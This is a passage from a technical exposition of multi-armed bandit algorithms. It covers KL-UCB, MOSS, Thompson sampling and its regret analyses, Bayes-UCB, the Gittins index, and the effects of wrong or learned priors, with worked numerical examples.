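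The term 3 ln ln t is included for the proof. It nearly doubles the right-hand side at 100 rounds, and Garivier and Cappé recommend dropping it in practice. Without it, the indices in the 100-round record are 0.78 for A and 0.68 for B. The Hoeffding bonus for the same level of evidence, $\sqrt{\ln t/(2n)}$, gives indices of 0.80 and 0.69.

The advantage is small near 0.5 and large near 0 or 1. These are the multiples of ln T in the leading terms for KL-UCB and for UCB with the smallest bonus above:

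| Mean rewards | KL-UCB | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 3.2 | 50 |

The last row resembles the click rates of online advertisements.

KL-UCB's bound also covers other rewards between 0 and 1, because yes-or-no rewards are the least concentrated around a given mean. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) points out that replacing kl(p, q) with the cruder measure 2(p − q)² turns KL-UCB into UCB. Because kl(p, q) is never smaller than 2(p − q)², KL-UCB has the better guarantee. For rewards with more than two values, KL-UCB may still fall short of the best possible constant, and the same paper studies a version that compares whole reward distributions instead of averages.

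### MOSS: removing the logarithm from the worst case

The Minimax Optimal Strategy in the Stochastic case, or MOSS, changes the bonus in a different way. Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, gave it the index

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\max\{\ln(T/(Kn_i)),\,0\}}{n_i}}.$$

The MOSS bonus disappears once an arm has had T/K plays. That is roughly how many plays it takes to tell two arms apart at the hardest gaps, which are of order $\sqrt{K/T}$. UCB1 still uses a near-certain confidence bound at that point. In the running example, an arm with 5,000 plays at the end of the game has a bonus of 0.06 under UCB1 and none under MOSS.

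With a smaller bonus, the best arm's index falls below its true mean more often. The probability of a shortfall greater than x is at most of order $K/(Tx^2)$, so the average shortfall is at most about $\sqrt{K/T}$ and its total effect over T rounds is at most about $\sqrt{KT}$. Audibert and Bubeck proved that regret is at most $49\sqrt{KT}$ and stated that careful tuning lowers the constant to 5.7. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, these bounds are about 6,930 and 806. Removing the logarithm therefore mainly affects how the bound grows, since even the tuned bound is only a little below UCB1's 858 at this horizon.

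MOSS requires the horizon as an input, and its gap-dependent bound has an extra factor of K. Audibert and Bubeck expected UCB1 to do better on a fixed problem over a long horizon. With many arms, MOSS can have much higher regret than a suitably tuned UCB. Suppose the rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, the horizon is K³ rounds, one inferior arm has a gap of 1/K and all the others have a gap of 1. The tuned UCB has regret of order K log K, while MOSS has regret of order at least K². MOSS's bonus for an arm disappears after K² plays of that arm, which is only about enough to detect a gap of 1/K, so in a substantial share of runs MOSS keeps playing the arm with that gap instead of the best one.

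A single algorithm can meet both goals. *A minimax and asymptotically optimal algorithm for stochastic bandits* (2017) introduced kl-UCB++, which attains both the Lai–Robbins constant and the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate when rewards come from an exponential family, such as yes-or-no rewards or normal rewards with known variance.

### What the proof assumes

The three-condition argument holds only if each arm's mean stays fixed, because it compares the average of past rewards with a single number, $\mu_i$, and counts plays using a constant gap. If an arm's mean drifts, the average mixes rewards from old and new conditions, and a narrow confidence interval may surround an outdated value.

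The proof uses independence only to apply Hoeffding's inequality, and a weaker condition is enough. Auer and colleagues point out that an arm's rewards need not be independent, as long as the expected value of each is $\mu_i$ whatever the arm's earlier rewards were. The arms don't have to be independent of one another either. All the headlines on a news site could do badly on the same day without affecting the proof, because the proof bounds the probability of each arm's errors separately and adds the bounds.

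The proof also requires a known range, or some other limit on extreme rewards, because this sets the size of the bonus. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, the bonus would have to be ten times as large. Normally distributed rewards have no range, but a known variance can be used instead. With a variance of 1, the same error probability requires a bonus twice the size of UCB1's. For rewards with heavier tails, a few extreme values can distort the plain average too easily. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that replacing it with a more robust estimate of the mean gives essentially the same logarithmic regret, as long as the variance is finite. In all these versions, the learner must know a limit on the noise in advance. If it assumes too little noise, its bonus may be too small to make it return to the best arm after a run of bad luck. UCB1-NORMAL, designed for normally distributed rewards, instead estimates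 each arm's variance from the data. Its regret is still logarithmic, although the proof relies on two probability bounds that Auer and colleagues could check only numerically.

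## How does Thompson sampling choose?

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward. In every round it draws one value from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. A rarely tried arm has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high even when its average reward is low. These high draws lead the algorithm to try uncertain arms, as the exploration bonus does in UCB.

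### The Beta–Bernoulli update

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of an arm's mean is before any data arrive. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior distribution. It multiplies the plausibility of each value by the probability of the observed rewards if that value were the true mean, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

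For yes-or-no rewards, which follow a Bernoulli distribution, the calculation is short. If an arm's mean is q, each success has probability q and each failure has probability 1 − q. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior density after S successes and F failures is therefore proportional to

$$q^{S}(1-q)^{F}.$$

This is the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, and the uniform prior is itself Beta(1, 1). The learner only has to store two parameters per arm, adding 1 to the first after a success and to the second after a failure. These parameters are sometimes called pseudo-counts (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*). A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α + β), and it narrows as α + β grows.

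In the 100-round record, A has 36 successes and 24 failures, so its posterior is Beta(37, 25), with a mean of 0.597 and a standard deviation of 0.062. B has 18 successes and 22 failures, so its posterior is Beta(19, 23), with a mean of 0.452 and a standard deviation of 0.076.

Kaufmann writes the posterior in a form that links it to the Lai–Robbins bound. After n plays with average $\hat\mu$, the posterior density at q is proportional to the prior density times $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu,q)}$. For B, this factor makes a mean of 0.6 about one-sixth as plausible as a mean of 0.45. KL-UCB uses the same measure of evidence, $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu,q)$, for its index.

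The posterior does not depend on how the learner chose its arms. Each choice depends only on past rewards and the learner's own randomness, so it carries no extra information about the means, and its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule. Unlike the UCB proof, Bayes' rule therefore needs no correction for the number of plays depending on the rewards.

### Playing each arm with the probability that it is best

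With independent priors on the arms, each round has three steps.

1. Draw a value $\theta_i$ from the posterior of every arm i.
2. Play the arm with the largest draw.
3. Update the posterior of that arm with the observed reward.

Replacing the draw in the first step with the posterior mean would give a greedy rule.

The draws have the same joint distribution as the learner's beliefs about the true means. The probability that B has the larger draw is therefore equal to the posterior probability that B has the larger mean:

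$$P(\theta_B > \theta_A \mid \text{history}) = P(\mu_B > \mu_A \mid \text{history}).$$

This property is called probability matching. In the 100-round record, the posterior means differ by 0.144, and the standard deviation of the difference between the draws is 0.098. B has the larger draw about 7 per cent of the time, so Thompson sampling plays B with that probability. The learner never has to calculate this figure, because playing the arm with the larger draw produces the right frequency.

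Given the same record, UCB1 is certain to play A in the next round, while Thompson sampling has a 7 per cent chance of playing B. If it played B and B succeeded, that chance would rise to about 9 per cent, and if B failed, it would drop to about 5.5 per cent.

In an example from Russo and colleagues, arms 1 and 2 have each had 1,000 plays, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 has had five plays with two successes. Thompson sampling plays arm 1 with a probability of about 0.82, arm 2 with a probability of about 0, and arm 3 with a probability of about 0.18. Arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1, so trying it again would be pointless, but arm 3 could still be the best. The epsilon-greedy rule would instead divide its exploratory plays equally among all three arms.

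Russo and colleagues also warn that the draw, which is a plausible success probability, is commonly misread as a simulated reward. If the learner instead simulated one success or failure for each arm and broke ties at random, it would play B about 43 per cent of the time in the 100-round record. With unlimited data this share would settle at 45 per cent, because a single simulated reward stays random however well the learner knows the arm's success probability.

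*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) handles rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 by adding a coin toss. After receiving a reward of 0.7, for example, the learner tosses a coin that succeeds with probability 0.7 and updates the posterior with the result. The coin's overall success probability equals the arm's mean reward, so every guarantee for yes-or-no rewards still holds. However, the toss adds noise, so the learner can't distinguish an arm that always gives exactly 0.5 from one that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability.

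### The Bayesian analysis

The simplest guarantee for Thompson sampling assumes that the true means are drawn from the learner's prior, which makes the best arm, $A^*$, random too. By probability matching, the arm that Thompson sampling plays has the same distribution as $A^*$, given the history. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) gives a short proof based on this fact.

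Let $U_t(i)$ be any upper confidence bound for arm i that the learner could compute from the history before round t. Because $A_t$ and $A^*$ have the same distribution given that history, $U_t(A_t)$ and $U_t(A^*)$ have the same average. Take UCB1's indices in the 100-round record, 0.99 for A and 0.93 for B. Thompson sampling plays A with probability 93 per cent, and A is the best arm with probability 93 per cent, so the index of the played arm and the index of the best arm both average about 0.987. Subtracting one average and adding the other changes nothing, which gives the expected regret in round t as

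$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{A^*}-\mu_{A_t}] = \mathbb{E}[U_t(A_t)-\mu_{A_t}] + \mathbb{E}[\mu_{A^*}-U_t(A^*)].$$

The first term measures how far the bound lies above the mean of the arm played, and this gap shrinks as that arm gets more plays. The second term is positive only if the bound for the best arm tends to fall below that arm's true mean, which rarely happens with a good confidence bound.

UCB satisfies a similar relation, with an inequality instead of an equation. It plays the arm with the highest index, so $U_t(A_t)$ is at least $U_t(A^*)$ in every round. This inequality holds only for the confidence bound that UCB uses, whereas Thompson sampling's equation holds for every confidence bound, even though the algorithm computes none of them. A better confidence bound therefore gives a better guarantee for Thompson sampling without any change to the algorithm.

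To get a concrete result, Russo and Van Roy insert confidence intervals with half-width $c/\sqrt{n}$ after n plays, where $c = \sqrt{2+6\ln T}$.

1. Each arm's intervals contain its true mean throughout the game with probability at least 1 − 1/T, so the intervals of all K arms do so with probability at least 1 − K/T. The remaining cases add at most K to regret.
2. While the intervals hold, the upper bound exceeds the mean of the arm played by at most $2c/\sqrt{n}$.
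3. Over $N_i$ plays of arm i, these amounts add up to at most $2c\,(1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt{N_i})$, which is less than $4c\sqrt{N_i}$.
4. The play counts sum to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when all K arms get an equal share. It is therefore at most $\sqrt{KT}$.

Allowing a little for each arm's first play and for failed intervals, the result is

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le 4\sqrt{KT(2+6\ln T)} + 2K.$$

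Regret is thus of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, the same as UCB1's gap-independent bound. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about 4,285. If both means come from uniform priors, choosing an arm at random in every round has a Bayesian regret of only 1,667, so the bound is useful for its growth rate rather than its value at this horizon. Bubeck and Liu later removed the logarithm by using the confidence bounds from the analysis of MOSS in the same equation. Another proof approach uses the information ratio, which compares the regret of a round with what the learner finds out about the best arm.

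Russo and Van Roy's result requires rewards between 0 and 1 and a correct model, meaning that the true means are drawn from the prior and the rewards follow the distributions used in the update. The arms need not be independent. If the learner knew that the two means in the running example sum to 1.1, it could include this in the prior and learn about A from each play of B. The bound would still hold, although the confidence intervals in the proof do not use this connection.

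Even with a correct prior, Thompson sampling is not the best possible rule. But Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that with such a prior and independent arms, it makes at most twice as many wrong choices on average as any other rule.

### Why the frequentist analysis is harder

Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so a bound on it does not limit regret for particular means, such as 0.6 and 0.5. To bound regret for those means, a proof has to treat them as fixed and the prior as part of the algorithm. The proof can no longer use probability matching, because the true best arm is not random and the posterior describes only the learner's beliefs.

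The UCB argument does not carry over directly, because it relies on the best arm's index almost always being above the arm's true mean. A Thompson draw has no such upward bias. Even after thousands of plays, when A's posterior is a narrow peak around 0.6, about half of A's draws fall below 0.6. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) point out in *Thompson Sampling* that this alone makes the standard proof fail.

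The best arm may also look bad early on, and then the learner rarely plays it. UCB protects against this with a bonus that stays large until the learner has played the arm enough. Under Thompson sampling, the chance of playing the inferior arm depends on how often the learner has played the best arm and what results it got.

Suppose A's first five plays all fail, which has a probability of about 1 per cent. A's posterior is then Beta(1, 6). If B's draws have settled near 0.5, A's draw exceeds them with probability of about $0.5^6$, or 1 in 64, so the learner plays B about 63 times on average before it returns to A. After ten straight failures, the average wait would be about 2,000 rounds.

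Long waits are rare enough to add little to expected regret. Each extra failure doubles the wait, but a streak one failure longer is only 0.4 times as likely, so its contribution to expected regret is 0.8 times as large. Summed over opening streaks of every length, these waits add less than 1 to expected regret, whereas under the greedy rule the wait can last forever.

Agrawal and Goyal analyzed these waiting times to prove the first logarithmic regret bound for Thompson sampling. For two arms, the bound is of order $\ln T/\Delta + 1/\Delta^3$. In the running example, the $1/\Delta^3$ term is 1,000 before any constant factor, which already equals the regret of playing B in all 10,000 rounds. Their bound for more than two arms was even looser, because other inferior arms can interrupt the return to the best one, and the proof assumed the worst possible pattern of interruptions.

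### Reaching the Lai–Robbins constant

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos first proved that Thompson sampling attains the best possible long-run constant in July 2012, 79 years after Thompson proposed the method. They assumed yes-or-no rewards and a uniform prior. In their argument below, A is the best arm and B is the inferior one.

1. Show that the learner does not neglect A for long. For some power b between 0 and 1, A has had more than $t^b$ plays by round t, except with probabilities so small that their sum over all rounds is finite. If A had fewer plays, there would have to be a very long run of rounds with only B. Halfway through such a run, B's draws would have settled near 0.5, and A's draw would then have to lose in every remaining round, which is very unlikely.
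2. Once A has that many plays, its draws almost never fall more than $\sqrt{6\ln t/N_A}$ below its true mean, where $N_A$ is the number of plays of A. This margin shrinks towards zero, so B needs a draw of nearly 0.6 to win.
3. Compare B's draw with a high quantile of its posterior, which the draw exceeds with probability $1/(t\ln T)$. Over the whole game, this accounts for at most two plays of B on average.
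4. That quantile is always below a KL-UCB index. B therefore gets hardly any more plays than KL-UCB would allow, which is about $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(0.5,0.6)$.

For K arms, the result is that for every ε > 0

$$\bar R_T \le (1+\varepsilon)\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\Delta_i\,(\ln T+\ln\ln T)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)} + C,$$

where C depends on ε and the means but not on T. Since ε can be as small as desired, the leading constant in the running example is 4.9, the Lai–Robbins value.

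At a fixed horizon, C matters a great deal. In the running example, the Lai–Robbins leading term at 10,000 rounds is only 45, but one of the quantities that Kaufmann and colleagues include in C allows about 1,900 extra plays of B when ε is 0.1, a regret of 191. Their simulations are a better guide to Thompson sampling's actual regret, and in them it did better than KL-UCB.

Two months later, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, reached the same constant by a shorter route. They choose a threshold y between the two means and write p for the probability that A's draw exceeds it. Consider only the rounds in which B's draw is below y. The learner plays A whenever A's draw is above y, and it can play B only when A's draw is below y. Hence

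$$P(\text{play B}) \le \frac{1-p}{p}\,P(\text{play A}).$$

The probability p changes only when the learner plays A, so between two plays of A there are on average at most (1 − p)/p such plays of B. As the learner plays A more, this ratio falls towards zero so quickly that its expected sum is finite, so these rounds add only a constant to regret. The remaining rounds, in which B's draw is above y, become rare after about $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(0.5,y)$ plays of B, and moving y close to 0.6 gives the Lai–Robbins constant.

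If y is a fixed fraction of the gap away from the best mean, the same argument also gives a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. This bound answered a question that Chapelle and Li had posed the same year. Agrawal and Goyal noted that their earlier result implied only a bound of order $T^{2/3}$, which is no better than the bound for explore-then-commit with a fixed schedule.

They later studied a version that draws from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average, with variance 1/n after n plays. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Thompson Sampling and UCB*, give its worst-case bound as order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, which has no logarithm of the horizon. They describe each draw as the average plus a random bonus, whereas UCB adds a fixed bonus. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1 but need not be normally distributed. This version explores more than the Beta version because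 its draws are about twice as spread out when means are near 0.5. In the 100-round record, it plays B with a probability of about 23 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the Beta version.

These frequentist theorems hold for any fixed true means and don't assume a correct prior, but the learner has to start from a particular diffuse prior, such as the uniform one, and use a suitable reward model. For yes-or-no rewards that means the Beta update, and for other bounded rewards either the coin toss or normal draws with enough spread. If the prior is confident and wrong, the best arm's draws could stay low for a very long time. When Kaufmann reviewed the theory in 2016, Thompson sampling had been proved to attain the Lai–Robbins constant only for specific priors.

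### Bayes-UCB

Bayes-UCB uses the same posteriors without the random draws. Its index for an arm is the posterior quantile of level

$$1-\frac{1}{t(\ln t)^c},$$

and it plays the arm with the highest index. With c = 0, the learner believes that the true mean exceeds the index with probability 1/t, so the index becomes more cautious about ruling an arm out as the game goes on. After 100 rounds this is the 99 per cent quantile. The 100-round record then gives the following values.

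| Method | Arm A | Arm B | Next play |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | A |
| KL-UCB without the ln ln t term | 0.78 | 0.68 | A |
| Bayes-UCB with c = 0 | 0.73 | 0.63 | A |
| Thompson sampling | random, usually 0.53 to 0.66 | random, usually 0.38 to 0.53 | A with probability 93% |

The original analysis covered yes-or-no rewards with a uniform prior. Its quantile used ln T in place of ln t, and *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) reports that the proof required c ≥ 5. Kaufmann's later theorem covers one-parameter exponential families and any prior whose density is positive at every possible mean. It requires c ≥ 7 and a slightly modified index. To use this index, the learner must know a range that contains all the means and stops short of the extreme values, which are 0 and 1 for yes-or-no rewards.

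A prior of this kind can be badly wrong without changing the long-run constant, because it contributes only a fixed factor to the posterior, while the data contribute $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu,q)}$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of plays. Kaufmann also sees a practical advantage for Bayes-UCB when the posterior has no simple formula, because it can estimate its quantile from many posterior samples, whereas Thompson sampling bases each choice on a single sample per arm.

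## Is Thompson sampling the best a Bayesian can do?

Thompson sampling is not the best rule for a learner that trusts its prior, because it ignores how many rounds remain and how much the learner would learn from each play. The learner could in principle calculate the rule with the highest average reward, but this is usually impractical. Thompson sampling is a fairly good substitute when the prior is right, though it can lose a lot of reward when the prior is wrong.

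### The best plan

Suppose two yes-or-no arms have independent uniform priors. Four numbers, the successes and failures of each arm, then determine the posterior. Each play moves the learner to one of two new posteriors, and the current posterior gives the probability of each. The bandit problem has become a planning problem with known probabilities, in which the state is the posterior π. Let $V_n(\pi)$ be the highest expected total reward with n rounds left, $m_i(\pi)$ the posterior mean of arm i, and π′ the posterior after the next play. Then $V_0 = 0$ and

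$$V_n(\pi) = \max_i\Bigl\{m_i(\pi) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{n-1}(\pi') \mid \text{play } i\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The learner can solve this by working backwards from the last round. It never needs to randomise, because tossing a coin between two arms earns an average of what each would earn, which cannot exceed the better of the two.

A learner has two rounds to choose between a sure option that pays 0.52 and an untried arm with a uniform prior on its success probability. The best plan tries the arm first, even though its expected reward is only 0.5. If the arm succeeds, its posterior mean rises to 2/3 and the learner plays it again; otherwise the learner switches to the sure option. This plan earns 1.093 on average, compared with 1.04 from taking the sure option twice. With only one round left, the best plan would take the sure option. Thompson sampling would play the untried arm with probability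 0.48 whether one round or two remained. Over the two rounds it earns 1.041 on average, barely more than always taking the sure option.

For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the same calculation would have to cover more than 400 trillion possible records.

### The Gittins index

Planning is far simpler if future rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ below 1, a reward t rounds from now has weight $\gamma^t$, as if the game ended with probability 1 − γ after every round. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that the learner can then score each arm without considering the others, and that playing the arm with the highest score is optimal.

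Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the score as a comparison with a sure payment. Suppose the learner can play one uncertain arm for as long as it likes, then switch for good to a fixed payment per round. The Gittins index is the payment at which trying the arm once more is exactly as good as switching now. *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2013) gives an equivalent description, the highest long-term reward per play obtainable from the arm's current state. With discounting, this is

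$$G(\pi) = \sup_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t X_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]},$$

where τ is any rule for when to stop playing the arm, based on its results so far.

For an untried arm with a uniform prior and γ = 0.9, stopping at the first failure gives a ratio of about 0.68. Under the best rule, the learner continues after a failure if it follows a long enough run of successes. This raises the ratio to about 0.70, which is the index. The arm's expected reward is 0.5, so the extra 0.20 is the value of being able to continue if the arm turns out to be good. With γ = 0.99 the index is about 0.87, because the learner has longer to benefit from finding a good arm.

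The index has the same role as UCB's, but it comes from an exact optimisation rather than a confidence bound. It also depends on stronger assumptions, namely that the arms are independent under the prior and that an arm's state stays the same while the learner plays the others. If the learner knew that the two means in the running example sum to 1.1, scoring the arms separately would no longer give the best plan. Even a yes-or-no arm has infinitely many possible posteriors, so Scully and Terenin point to methods that approximate or bound the index in practice.

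### Why the discounted optimum can stop learning

The Gittins rule can settle on an inferior arm forever. Suppose one option always pays 0.6, the other is an untried arm with a uniform prior, and γ = 0.9. According to *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), the optimal rule in this setting is to experiment only while the index exceeds the sure payoff. The learner starts with the untried arm because its index is 0.70. If the first play fails, the index drops to about 0.50 and the learner takes the sure payment. That payment gives no information about the other arm, so the index stays at 0.50 and the learner never tries that arm again.

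If the abandoned arm's true mean is 0.8, the first play fails with probability 0.2, and the learner then loses 0.2 in every later round. This case alone adds about 400 to expected regret over 10,000 rounds, and the amount grows linearly with the number of rounds. Thompson sampling would still play the arm with probability 0.16 after the failure, so it could still learn that the arm is better.

Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that this is a general feature of the discounted optimum. Qu and colleagues report his result that the optimal policy eventually settles on a single arm with probability one, and that this arm is inferior with positive probability. Economists call this incomplete learning. Settling on an inferior arm can still be optimal because, with γ = 0.9, rewards after round 50 make up only about half of one per cent of the total weight. If the goal is to minimise undiscounted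 regret, however, this rule solves the wrong problem.

### Thompson sampling as regularised greed

Qu and colleagues looked for an objective that involves neither a horizon nor discounting and still penalises incomplete learning. Let $r_t$ be the expected regret of the next choice, given the current posterior. Their objective is the sum of its squares over an unlimited number of rounds. If expected regret stayed above some fixed level forever, this sum would be infinite. A finite sum limits Bayesian regret at every horizon:

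$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{T\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0} r_t^2\Bigr]}.$$

Under Thompson sampling, the squared expected regrets of the rounds have a finite sum. Russo and Van Roy showed that, for rewards between 0 and 1, each squared regret is at most K/2 times the information that the round is expected to give about which arm is best. The total information cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, for two arms that are equally likely to be best. With two such arms, Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds is therefore at most about 83, a much more useful bound than the 4,285 from the confidence-bound proof.

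The policy that minimises the sum may need to randomise, because squaring makes the objective curved and a mixture of two arms can do better than either. Thompson sampling solves a similar problem in each round. Write x for the expected reward of the next choice, which rises as the learner favours the arm with the higher posterior mean. With two arms, Thompson sampling chooses the x that minimises

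$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu_A,\mu_B)]-x\bigr)^2+\nu x,\qquad \nu=\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\mathrm{sign}(\mu_A-\mu_B)\bigr).$$

Minimising the first term alone would give the greedy choice. The second term penalises greed in proportion to ν, which is large when the learner is unsure which arm is better and a wrong choice would lose a lot of reward. In the 100-round record, the expected value of the better mean is about 0.600 and ν is about 0.027. The greedy choice has an expected reward of 0.597, while Thompson sampling has 0.587 because it tries B 7 per cent of the time. If ν is multiplied by any constant other than 1, some prior leads to incomplete learning.

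This form also shows a weakness of Thompson sampling. When it is uncertain which arm is better, it sometimes plays the apparently worse one even if there is no good reason to. Suppose the learner believes that one arm has a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first arm offers both a higher expected reward and more information, yet Thompson sampling plays the second 42 per cent of the time. The squared-regret optimum instead depends on whether playing an arm with a lower expected reward would reduce future regret.

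In simulations with two yes-or-no arms and uniform priors, Qu and colleagues found that an approximation to this optimum had 30 per cent less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. One standard step of policy improvement, which chooses each play as if Thompson sampling will be used for the rest, closed about 90 per cent of the gap. Information-directed sampling, which weighs squared regret against information gained, did about as well as the optimum. These comparisons cover only very short games, and minimising squared regret does not guarantee the lowest ordinary regret at any horizon.

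### At most twice as many mistakes

If we count wrong choices instead of lost reward, the factor-of-two theorem of Sellke and Valiant guarantees that, for every horizon, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many in expectation as the best plan for avoiding them. Guha and Munagala conjectured this in 2014 and proved it for two arms. Sellke and Valiant credit the general proof to an early version of the AI model GPT-5.6.

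The factor of two already appears in a single round. Let q, which is below one half, be the posterior probability that B is best. Playing A is a mistake with probability q. Thompson sampling makes a mistake whenever the arm it draws is not the best one, which has probability 2q(1 − q). In the 100-round record these probabilities are 7 and 13 per cent. The ratio of the second to the first is 2(1 − q), which approaches 2 as q falls towards zero, so no smaller factor could hold for every prior.

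For longer games, write $q_i$ for the probability that arm i is best and $D = 1-\sum_i q_i^2$ for the probability that two independent posterior draws disagree about the best arm. Let $L_n$ be the fewest expected mistakes possible over n rounds, and $L_{n|i}$ the fewest if the learner first sees one free result from arm i. The central inequality is

$$L_{n+1} \ge \frac{D}{2} + \sum_i q_i L_{n|i}.$$

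Thompson sampling's expected mistakes over n + 1 rounds are exactly D plus the same weighted average of its later mistakes. Doubling the inequality makes its first term D, and induction on the number of rounds then gives the theorem. The inequality has a short proof.

1. Take any plan for n + 1 rounds. For each arm i, build an imitator that gets one result from arm i for free and has only n rounds. It copies the plan but uses the free result in place of the plan's first play of arm i. If the plan never plays arm i, the imitator leaves out the last play instead.
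2. The imitator avoids one mistake if the play it leaves out was wrong. Choose i as the best arm in an independent posterior draw. It is then enough to show that the omitted play is wrong with probability at least D/2.
3. Compare the true arms with those in the independent draw. When the two disagree about the best arm, the draw's best arm has the higher mean in half of all cases, by symmetry.
4. If the omitted play was nevertheless correct in such a case, the plan never played the draw's best arm. Exchange all the unplayed arms between the truth and the draw. The new pair is just as likely as the old one, the plan's record is unchanged, and the omitted play is now a mistake. Each such case therefore has an equally likely counterpart that supplies the missing probability.

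The exchange in step 4 works only if the arms are independent under the prior and change only when played. The rewards of a single arm may depend on one another in any way. The theorem also covers discounted problems, where later mistakes count for less.

However, regret weights each mistake by its gap, so a rule could make fewer mistakes than another and still lose more reward. The theorem therefore does not show that Thompson sampling has at most twice the lowest possible regret.

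### What a wrong prior costs

All these results average over a prior that the learner knows to be correct. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) instead fixes the true environment and examines how regret depends on p, the prior probability that the learner assigns to that environment. With two arms and two possible models, worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ when p is small and $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when p is close to 1. The lower bounds match these rates, but the upper bounds also require that no single reward shifts the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor.

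In their example of a poor prior, one arm succeeds half the time under both models. The second arm, which is actually better, succeeds with probability ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the alternative. For p = 0.01 and T = 10,000, they set Δ to about 0.035. Thompson sampling at first plays the better arm only about once in 100 rounds, and plays of the first arm give no evidence about which model is true. Even 100 plays of the better arm typically multiply the odds on the true model by only about 3. Because the poor prior slows the evidence that would correct it, the learner spends most of the game on the inferior arm, losing an average of 0.035 each time.

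A prior that gives the truth zero weight is worse still, because Bayes' rule can never raise that weight above zero. Over a very long horizon, any positive weight is enough in a fixed problem of this kind. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that this helps little when a news site makes only a few recommendations before a reader leaves.

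They assume that the environments do come from some true prior, but the learner uses a different one. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two, the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, using the wrong prior changes Thompson sampling's expected reward by at most

$$2T^2\varepsilon.$$

In each round, the two priors lead to choice probabilities that differ by at most 2ε on average. The chance that the choices ever diverge over T rounds is therefore at most 2Tε. Since a divergence can affect the reward in up to T rounds, the expected total rewards differ by at most 2T²ε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 2 out of a maximum reward of 10 after 10 rounds. At 50 rounds it equals the maximum reward, so it is uninformative. The T² growth is unavoidable in the worst case, although the example that proves this has far more arms than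 rounds.

### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

If a learner faces many similar tasks, it can estimate the prior instead of guessing it. For yes-or-no arms with Beta priors, Simchowitz and colleagues show that an error of ε requires a number of earlier tasks proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Each task must include at least two plays of the same arm, because one result per task helps to estimate the average success rate across tasks but not how much that rate varies.

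They tested this on ten-round games with six arms in two groups of three, where arms in the same group had strongly correlated means. A learner that estimated only the prior means soon beat one with a fixed, wrong prior, but then levelled off. A learner that also estimated the correlations, using 5,000 exploratory tasks, eventually performed nearly as well as one that knew the true prior. That comparison excludes the reward lost during the exploratory tasks.

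Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) do without an explicit prior in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*. They train a sequence model on past tasks to predict an arm's next outcome from its earlier ones and from side information, such as a news headline. In each round, the model fills in all of each arm's missing outcomes, feeding each simulated outcome back in before generating the next. The learner then plays the arm with the highest average of observed and simulated outcomes. If the model is correct, this is Thompson sampling, because each arm's average is a posterior draw.

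Generating only one outcome would again replace a posterior draw with a simulated reward. A fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side both have an even chance of heads on the next toss, but one toss reveals everything about the second coin and almost nothing about the first. The difference appears only in longer simulated sequences. Cai and colleagues bound Bayesian regret by the model's prediction error on past data, so a developer can check the quality of the learned prior before deployment.

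*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to choices that depend on the user. With a perfect model, its bound on total regret is $\sqrt{KHT/2}$, where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the best choices given the side information. An informative headline lowers H and therefore lowers the bound.

### Favouring one arm without a prior

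A company may want especially low regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, asked what such favouritism costs any algorithm, Bayesian or not. Let $B_i$ be the worst-case regret over all problems in which arm i is best. For normally distributed noise, he proved that, up to constant factors, every algorithm must satisfy

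$$B_i \ge \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{T}{B_j}.$$

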